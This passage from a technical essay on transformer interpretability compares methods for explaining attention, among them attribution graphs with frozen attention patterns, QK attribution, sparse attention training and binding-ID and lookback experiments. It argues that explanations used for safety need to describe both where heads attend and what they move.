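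Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as "prediction-specific constants", so no edge in their graph represents a vector's effect on where a head attends. In the indirect-object task, the routes they find consist largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. But an edge for an S-inhibition head measures only how much that head adds to the last word's residual stream. The graph has no edge for the head's main effect, which is to change where the name-mover heads attend.

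### Routes compared with patching

The method is fast because it needs only one run of the model. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 indirect-object texts. ACDC, an automated circuit search based on patching, takes 8 minutes for a batch of that size on a single GPU.

This speed let Ferrando and Voita study how Llama 2 7B processes ordinary text. They found that heads attending to the previous token and heads joining the pieces of a word were important across many kinds of text, while some other components were active mainly on code or multilingual text. For function words such as prepositions, the pattern of contributions largely revealed the word's part of speech.

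Information-flow routes also need no second text for comparison. Ferrando and Voita argue that this is an advantage because patching results depend on which second text the researcher chooses. They tested this with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. Earlier patching work had compared these sentences with versions whose first year ended in "01".

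Ferrando and Voita recorded how often each head appeared in the routes. Changing the year to "01" made little difference. They explain that the model still has to compare numbers to rule out "00". When they changed the year to "00", the heads known for making the comparison became less important.

The result shows that the choice of contrast text matters, but does not undermine the earlier patching result. A head can appear equally often in the routes for two texts and still write different vectors in each, and patching tests the effect of that difference. With "01", the heads may still compare years but make a different range of answers more likely.

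The routes also include many heads that are not specific to the task. In the indirect-object texts, several heads outside the known circuit appeared in almost every graph. They appeared just as often when the text contained three different names, so comparing the two sets of graphs removed them. This comparison again relies on a contrast text, but the researcher can choose it after seeing the full graph.

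In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found that routes give larger and more generic circuits than path patching. They used both methods to compare languages in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. How often each head appeared in the English version of the indirect-object task correlated at 0.72 with how often it appeared in the Chinese version. The correlation was still 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task on verb tense, perhaps because both rely on generic heads. Zhang and colleagues used path patching to check what the shared heads do, and relied on routes where patching was impractical. For example, Chinese verbs have no separate past-tense form, so there was no matched pair of texts to patch between.

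Another limitation is that the scores do not depend on which token the model predicts, because the proximity formula compares each vector with the residual stream, not with a token's logit. Chen and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small, using texts with three different names. The routes assigned one of the names 7.2% of the credit for predicting that same name and 7.2% for predicting another name in the text. With UNPACK, the shares were 23.9% and 8.7%.

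Even so, the two methods were almost equally good at finding influential tokens. Chen and colleagues set the input embeddings to zero one after another, once starting with the most important token and once with the least important. They measured the gap between the answer's probability curves for the two orders. The gap was 0.084 for the routes, 0.085 for UNPACK and about zero for a random order. The routes can therefore identify the tokens that matter without showing which answer each one supports.

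### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

Attribution graphs connect features, which are easier to interpret than whole vectors. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. Since the MLPs' nonlinearity would prevent a simple account of how one feature affects another, they replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using only a few active features at a time. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{(k)}$ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, the reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

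$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{(k)}$$

The result is an approximation. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test texts. Ameisen and colleagues chose texts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

To study one text, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". It adds the transcoder's error at each MLP as a constant and reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run. On that text, its activations and output match the original's exactly. But it may compute them differently, so they also strengthen or weaken features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. Their predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

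Freezing the attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose a feature $s$ at position $j$ has strength $z_s$ and writes along the direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ at position $i$ reads along the direction $r_t$. Through a single head, and leaving out normalisation, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$z_s \; A_{ij} \; r_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s$$

The full edge is the sum over all such paths, including those through the residual stream and through chains of heads. Apart from constant terms, a feature's input before the threshold that determines whether it is active is exactly the sum of the edges into it.

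If the source feature has a strength of 2, the attention weight is 0.6 and the last factor is 1.5, the edge is 1.8. Doubling the feature's strength doubles the edge to 3.6 as long as the weight stays fixed. In the original model, the stronger feature might also raise the attention score. If this raised the weight to 0.9, the contribution would be 5.4. The contribution would also depend on every other feature that affects the head's scores. Freezing the attention pattern leaves out the feature's effect on the weight.

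Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs capture OV circuits but leave out QK circuits. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to those three letters but almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

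Freezing attention patterns remains standard practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, still describes attribution graphs as using frozen patterns, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them in its study of how models plan ahead. Leaving out how these patterns form also affects methods built on the graphs, including a detector that uses them to check a model's written reasoning.

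### "Sally" because of "Sally"

Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" for many texts because the graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" at the earlier name to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. In effect, it shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not that the heads attended there because the word before the earlier "Sally" was "Aunt", which is also the current word. Older work on induction heads had already explained this step, and the researchers concede that the new method could be seen as a regression.

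The second failure was on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", which the graph traces to the letter "B" in the list of options and to a feature active on the tokens after it. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step determined which option the heads attended to, and the graph holds attention fixed.

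A researcher who knows about induction heads can supply the step missing from the "Sally" graph. The graph for the history question leaves more unexplained, and Ameisen and colleagues could only offer a hypothesis, based on features they found to be active on correct answers.

### Adding the reasons for attention

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain why heads attend where they do. They first compute "head loadings", which measure how much each head contributes to an edge. They then use QK attribution to explain the attention scores of the heads that contribute most.

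An edge that spans many layers is hard to assign to particular heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, possible paths over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge between two positions can then pass through several heads in parallel but not in sequence.

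With this choice, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the text under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because two alternatives that kept the transcoders accumulated more error from layer to layer, so unexplained error terms dominated the graphs.

For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

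$$L_h = z_{js}\, z_{it}\; A^{h}_{ij}\; \phi_t^\top W^{h}_{OV}\, \phi_s$$

where $\phi_s$ and $\phi_t$ are the features' directions and $z_{js}$ and $z_{it}$ their strengths. Like an information-flow route, the loading multiplies routing by content. QK attribution then explains the score behind $A^{h}_{ij}$.

For the "Sally" text, a small set of heads carried the name to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores depended partly on features for names in general and partly on a narrower group of features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt and uncle features at "Sally" from the score calculations only, so the content available there stayed the same. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally", which is direct evidence that routing determined the answer.

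The experiment involved about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the attention patterns of all other heads were also frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Other heads had apparently been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

Kamath and colleagues also traced how "Sally" came to carry the information that it followed "Aunt". Earlier heads attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" because features for a first name matched features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads acted as previous-token heads in this text, but their attention scores depended on the words as well as their order. The analysis did not cover position, which would matter if the text mentioned several people with titles.

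### Opposites and correct answers

Haiku completes the French text "Le contraire de "petit" est "" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not show what reversed the meaning. Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges. A head's loading depends on its OV circuit turning the source feature into the target feature, so the reversal happens in the content these heads write.

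Whether the heads perform this reversal depends on their queries. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features in the queries, "large" became much less likely, and the model began predicting "petit" itself and French words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Weakening features for adjectives in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. So the routing determines whether the model uses the content that reverses the word.

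In the history question, the heads attend to features for a correct answer, and changing those features in the keys changes Haiku's choice. Part of the attention score comes from a constant bias on the query side, so the heads favour correct answers even without a special signal at the current position. The score rises further when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The features seemed to come from combining "1945" with information about the end of the war, but error terms hid the contributions from other positions.

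### When the choice of head gives the answer

In another example, the source features were similar for opposite answers, but different heads carried them. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

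Instead, they found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". "Concordance" heads attend more strongly when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads when it does not. The concordance heads' OV circuits write features for a plausible property, and the discordance heads' OV circuits write features for a statement that does not fit. The comparison takes place in the QK circuits, where the pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. The pair "banana" and "red" does the reverse.

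To test this, the researchers replaced yellow features with red ones in the queries of both groups of heads, leaving the word "yellow" in the text. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch may be enough to reject it.

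The same concordance heads also responded when the model was asked whether a simple sum was correct. They attended more from "23" to "5" in 18 + 5 = 23 than from "23" to "6" in the false sum 18 + 6 = 23. The attention scores depended on features for numbers separated by intervals of five. Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

A graph with frozen attention would show features at "banana" supporting "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other, but it would leave out the comparison between the fruit and the colour that determines the answer. Head loadings show that different heads are involved, and QK attribution shows why they attend where they do.

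The extended graphs still use the attention weights the model produced. They attach the feature pairs behind those weights to edges as extra information, rather than treating the pairs as edges whose effects add up with the others. Researchers also still have to inspect the competition between positions in the softmax by hand.

### Training a model to attend less

Another way to make these graphs easier to explain is to reduce the number of connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed. With $q_i$ and $k_j$ as the query and key vectors, the gate is open with probability

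$$P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The head then writes

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Because the gates act after the softmax, the remaining weights can sum to less than one. A head with nothing useful to read can close all its gates, so it does not need an attention sink.

Draye and colleagues continued training existing models with a penalty on the number of open gates. The training procedure automatically strengthened the penalty while the model's prediction loss was below a chosen limit and weakened it when the loss was too high. The final models used only a tiny fraction of their possible attention connections:

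| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models came within 0.01 of their target loss, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of standard tests. In GPT-2, the average head had far fewer than one open connection per position.

The circuits also became smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, down from 61 in the original model. Across several tasks and both models, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many attention connections as the new ones.

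Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. For each edge, they measured how much of its strength disappeared when they blocked a particular head or query–key pair. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. These measurements took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero.

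For the text "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried 80% of the effect from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. All five heads attended from the last position to "large". Their queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, and their keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

Draye and colleagues regard this as agreeing with the result for Claude. Both studies find heads that turn a word into its opposite. However, "opposite" entered the heads through the keys in sparse GPT-2, while Kamath and colleagues changed Claude's answer by weakening "opposite" in the queries. The two models therefore appear to use similar content but different information to direct attention to it.

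These simpler explanations apply to the sparse, retrained model. The extra training changed its weights, so its circuits may differ from those in the original model, even when both models give the same answer. The comparison of attribution graphs covers only GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would have been too expensive.

### Replacing attention layers

Standard attribution graphs replace the MLPs with interpretable features but keep the original attention heads. Before the attention problem in *Circuit Tracing* had a practical solution, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the researchers could not solve the training problems.

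Multi-token transcoders, which learn features together with how to move them between positions, were more successful. Each feature moves according to its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Restricting each feature to a single head required about two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that groups of heads often move a feature together. But because these transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, they cannot explain those patterns.

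Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the attention heads themselves with heads whose OV circuits each write along one direction, and only a few of these heads are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, including the feature pairs behind the attention scores. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

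By April 2026, OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, had extended this approach to Qwen3-1.7B. The team calls the result a "complete replacement model" because it replaces both the MLPs and the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the graphs have separate nodes for MLP features and attention features. Selecting an attention node shows the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contributed most to its attention scores, so users can see an explanation of its routing as well as the content it writes.

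Replacing more of a model creates more places where the replacement can differ from the original. Even with only the MLPs replaced, the best transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model changed the top prediction on half the test texts. Researchers therefore still need to run experiments on the original model to confirm that it uses the mechanism in the graph.

Some methods, including the ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues, trace attention scores without a replacement model. UNPACK also does this while holding the attention patterns fixed, so a method can fix these patterns and still examine how they arose.

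Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK's breakdown of the attention scores predicts the effect of removing a component's influence. They measured how much each component's contribution to a head's scores varied between positions, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. They then subtracted the component's vector from the inputs of later attention layers and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

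The strong correlation shows that the scores help identify important components, but not that routing caused the damage. Subtracting a vector from an attention layer's input changes the layer's queries, keys and values together. Testing the routing alone would require removing the vector from the queries and keys but not the values, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Sally".

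## The case for separation and the objections to it

An explanation can name the heads behind an answer without settling why they read from certain positions or what they took from there. The argument that a safety explanation must settle both has four premises:

1. A head's output depends on two functions with separate parameters: one sets its attention weights and the other sets the content.
2. Different pairs of routing and content can produce the same output.
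3. Those pairs lead to different behaviour on some new inputs.
4. People use safety explanations to predict how a model will behave on new inputs.

If all four premises hold, a safety explanation that relies on a head must state both the head's routing and its content. The attention equation implies that a head has these two functions and that different pairs of them can produce equal outputs. Whether such pairs occur in trained models and lead to different behaviour is an empirical question. The last premise is a claim about what people want from explanations.

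### Two functions with a shared input

Because routing and content are computed from the same residual stream, training can change a head's routing without changing its query and key weights. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the query and key weights frozen at their random initial values. Induction heads still formed, because training the other parameters changed the stream to which those frozen weights were applied.

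In another design, Dong and colleagues replaced each attention pattern with a fixed random matrix, which mixes positions the same way for every text. The table shows accuracy on four tasks.

| Task | Fully trained | Random query and key weights | Fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Repeated induction steps | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
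| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

One objection to the terms themselves is that the choice of position also carries information. If the contents are the same in two texts, a head's outputs differ by $\sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j$, so everything the output reveals about which text the model received comes from the attention weights. Claude's answer about the colour of a banana likewise depended on which heads attended to "banana". Both content and routing therefore carry information.

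When mixing is fixed, routing cannot carry information about the text. Performance on retrieval then drops sharply, but performance on judging reviews does not, so the importance of routing depends on the task. An experimenter can still change the weights and the contents separately, so this objection does not affect the definitions. But it means that no single division of the output's information into a routing share and a content share holds for all tasks.

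### Equal outputs and different rules

An earlier example had a head whose output stayed the same when both its weights and its contents were swapped. Such coincidences need no special numbers. Suppose each weight $A_{ij}$ changes by a small amount $\delta_j$. The head's output stays exactly the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j = 0$$

The content vectors span at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so these conditions amount to at most $d_{\text{head}} + 1$ equations. When there are more positions than equations, a nonzero solution always exists. A head with $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ that reads from more than 65 positions could therefore have written the same vector with different attention weights.

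Not every difference of this kind has consequences. If two positions hold the same content in every text, moving attention between them never changes the output. An explanation only has to capture differences that would change the model's behavior on the inputs of interest. Experiments have to show that such differences occur in trained models.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings such as "))((", where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few judged by the first bracket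 alone.

Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest. Models that had such a head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. Models that performed equally well in training had thus learned different rules, and examining their routing helped to distinguish them. The study did not measure what the heads wrote, so although it supports the premise about new inputs, it does not directly compare pairs of routing and content.

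### Labels that bind words together

The distinction is hardest to maintain when the content a head moves is itself an address. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model needs a record that "Bob" belongs with "Thailand".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair a matching label, which they call a binding ID. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are approximately

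$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the person and the country. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the labels, which depend only on the pair's number.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B with interchange experiments (activation patching between two texts). When they replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text, the model assigned the new country to Alice. When they altered the rotary encodings so that the two countries or the two people swapped positions, the answers barely changed. The model was therefore not simply matching people and countries by their position in the text.

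They then swapped only the labels. They used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the second label and the first, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. They did the same for the people. The table shows accuracy, counting the original pairing as correct.

| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
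| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of equal size | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of labels reverses the pairing, and swapping both restores it. The labels also transfer between tasks. In texts with three pairs, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the question about capitals, compared with 0.33 for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task on which the model used another method.

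A head's keys could use one part of $\Gamma_A(a,k)$, the label $b_A(k)$, to determine whether the head attends to the country, while its values use the other part, $f_A(a)$, to move the country's name. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses labels that lie close together and speculated that attention heads compare them, but they did not test individual heads. Changing the stream at a country alters both the keys and the values there, so their experiment shows that labels determine the pairing but does not separate the two circuits.

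### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called a "lookback", in which the model makes two copies of some reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier position beside the information to retrieve, called the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later position. The pointer enters a head's query and the address enters its key. When they match, the head attends to the earlier position and its OV circuit moves the payload to the later position.

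Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers in two lookbacks. It first uses the order in which the character and container appeared to determine whether the drink was mentioned first or second. It then uses the drink's place in the order to find the word "coffee".

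To test the second lookback, they wrote another story in which Carla acts first and pours tea. They copied the residual stream at the final position from this story into the original run, one layer at a time, and repeated the test on 80 pairs of stories. The answer depended on the layer:

- Between layers 34 and 52, it changed from "coffee" to "beer".
- After layer 56, it changed to "tea".

"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories. The copied vector pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. The second story contained no beer, so the word had to come from the original, whose keys and contents had not changed. The new queries at the final position must have redirected attention. After layer 56, the model had already retrieved a word, so the same kind of patch carried over the word "tea" itself.

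For the first lookback, Prakash and colleagues changed the labels at the drinks. They reversed the story's two sentences and copied the stream at each drink from that version to the same drink in the original. Each position kept its word but got the label for the other place in the order. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 also changed the answer to "beer".

A third lookback appears when the story states that one character can see what the other does. The model creates a label for that relation, with one copy at the sentence about visibility and another at the question. The researchers patched from a story in which the character could see into one in which she could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence alone worked only up to about layer 23, and patching the question and answer positions alone only after layer 31. Patching both worked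 from layer 10 onwards. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. This is the interaction between query and key in the expansion of $\Delta(q^\top k)$.

| Lookback | Pointer and address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Order of the character and container | Order of the drink |
| Answer | Order of the drink | The drink |
| Visibility | Label for who sees whom | Probably the order of the observed character |

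The order of the drink is a payload in the binding lookback and a pointer in the answer lookback, so whether it counts as routing or content depends on the lookback. Within each lookback the classification is clear, because patching in a pointer produces a different answer from patching in a payload. These experiments locate the steps in particular layers but don't identify the heads that carry them out.

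### Several pointers to the same position

A model can also have more than one pointer to the same word. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined lists of up to 20 pairs, such as people and what they love. Earlier work on lists of two or three pairs had concluded that models find the answer by the pair's position in the list. The paper considered two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word, which the model retrieved at an earlier step.

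The reflexive mechanism is needed because a position cannot attend to later positions. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot hold information about tea, although the position of "tea" can hold information about Tim. When answering a question about who loves tea, the model therefore cannot find "Tim" by looking for a copy of "tea" stored at the position of "Tim".

On an ordinary input, all the mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the final position's residual stream between two lists just before the model retrieved the answer:

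| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

Without patching, the answer is "tea". A positional pointer from the second text refers to the second pair, which gives "jam" in the original. A lexical pointer refers to Ann's pair and gives "ale", and a reflexive pointer refers to "pie".

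In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the patched answers, and many of the remaining errors fell on nearby groups. The researchers modelled the logit of the answer in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

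Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ index the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list, while each of the other terms affects a single group. In an ordinary run the three indices are equal, so we cannot tell from a correct answer how much each pointer contributed.

This formula's predicted distributions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A rule that used only the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The same mixture appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

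A reflexive pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the word "pie" itself. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the original list does not mention. Patching just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the patched vector held a pointer with nothing to refer to in the original list. Patching one layer later did, because the vector then held the answer.

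A purely positional explanation fits short lists but fails in the middle of long ones. This is the best evidence here that explanations which agree on familiar inputs can disagree on new ones. The balance between the mechanisms also shifts with the length of the text. When filler sentences added 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group.

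All three mechanisms determine where a head attends, and they can select the same position and so retrieve the same content. Recording where the head attended and what it copied would not distinguish them. Predicting behaviour on longer lists also requires knowing why the head attended there, which means examining the queries and keys.

The distinction between routing and content therefore applies to one head at one step. For a given head in a given run, both are well defined, with the attention weights as the routing and the vectors $W_{OV}\, x_j$ as the content. But the same information can be content at one step and affect routing at a later one, as happens with the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. An explanation of a whole answer has to describe both routing and content at every step that matters.

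### Computations spread over several heads

One objection to drawing the distinction separately for each head is that heads may be the wrong units. When Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple pieces, no query or key piece in the layer they examined belonged to only one head. The value and output pieces were also spread over several heads. An explanation of one head could therefore describe only an arbitrary part of a single computation.

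Their analysis still keeps queries and keys apart from values and outputs. The same layer has 15 active query pieces and 48 key pieces, but 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and affects the model mainly when it interacts with a key piece for "it" or "there" earlier in the text. The rule this gives is too broad, because the attention can reach an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Although the pieces span heads, the rule still gives a prediction about routing on new text.

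The pieces also show routing and content varying separately. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. A value piece in the last layer carries information about female gender from "princess" to "lost". The query and key pieces that route this information are active on nearly every token and appear to implement general attention to the previous token.

In this decomposition too, the information that one layer moves can affect where a later layer attends. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second of its four layers brings information about the opening bracket to "v", and part of that information helps form a third-layer query for opening symbols. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" cuts the probability to 0.015.

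An explanation cannot leave out heads entirely, because each head applies its own softmax. A query piece and a key piece may contribute to the scores of several heads, but each head normalizes its scores across positions separately. The appropriate unit may be a group of heads or a set of weight pieces, and in either case where information flows and what flows remain separate questions.

### The work of MLPs

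Another objection is that much of what a model does happens in its MLPs. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by continuing to train a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with either its attention heads or its MLPs frozen. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen heads memorised 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. The study concluded that this kind of memorisation requires training the MLPs, while the model can largely reuse its existing attention.

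Dong and colleagues obtained a similar result when their models had to memorise random pairs. The standard model recalled all of them, the model with random query and key weights recalled 69%, and a model with frozen MLPs recalled 19%. Freezing the MLPs also removed half of the trainable parameters, which explains part of the gap. The three models stored 2.98, 2.25 and 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, respectively.

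In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on problems where they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. They fitted a probe for the uncertainty of that prediction and compared the probe's error before and after each block. The MLPs reduced the error most. Late in training, attention patterns hardly changed while the vectors that attention moved kept getting more precise, so the patterns and the vectors can also develop at different times.

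The same study gives a reason not to ignore attention that seems unimportant. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its average error was only 0.0016 bits on sequences of the training length, but 1.79 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, where the complete model's error was 0.029 bits.

Describing where attention heads move information and what they move is therefore not enough wherever MLPs transform that information. The argument for separation is only that this description is necessary when a head matters to the behaviour. In the princess example, an MLP detects the verb "lost" and makes pronouns more likely, but the information that the pronoun should be female still has to come from "princess" through attention.

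### Prediction and control without a mechanism

The last premise, that people use safety explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs, has some support. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls estimates of performance on unfamiliar inputs critical for safe deployment, especially where labelled data is scarce. But predictions and interventions can be useful even if nobody knows the mechanism behind them. Feng and Steinhardt reversed nearly all of a model's answers by exchanging labels, without finding the heads that read those labels.

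Li and colleagues provide a clearer example. They took the models whose attention had predicted the nesting rule and forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This changed accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, the result depended on the type of head:

- Some heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change.
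- Other heads attend to those positions only if the string also ends on one, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with these heads followed the rule more after the change.

Both types of head are signs that a model follows the nesting rule, but the second type works against that rule. Li and colleagues therefore treat prediction and causal explanation as separate goals. Their predictions relied on having many models and two known candidate rules, conditions they acknowledge may not hold for real-world models.

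An explanation that omits most of the mechanism can still predict correctly on a new text. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the princess example to six weight pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model did. The same six pieces also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers restored whichever combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces did the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six-piece explanation had left out the pieces that suppress other answers.

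The pragmatic objection narrows the argument's conclusion. Someone who has tested a monitor on inputs like those it will encounter can rely on the results without knowing which heads produce the signal. They need to separate routing from content when a claim about how the model works is their reason for expecting the signal to hold on untested inputs, or when they use the explanation to decide what to change. For example, strengthening every head whose attention tracks nesting would probably weaken the rule in many of the bracket models.

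## Persuasion as a measured change in attention

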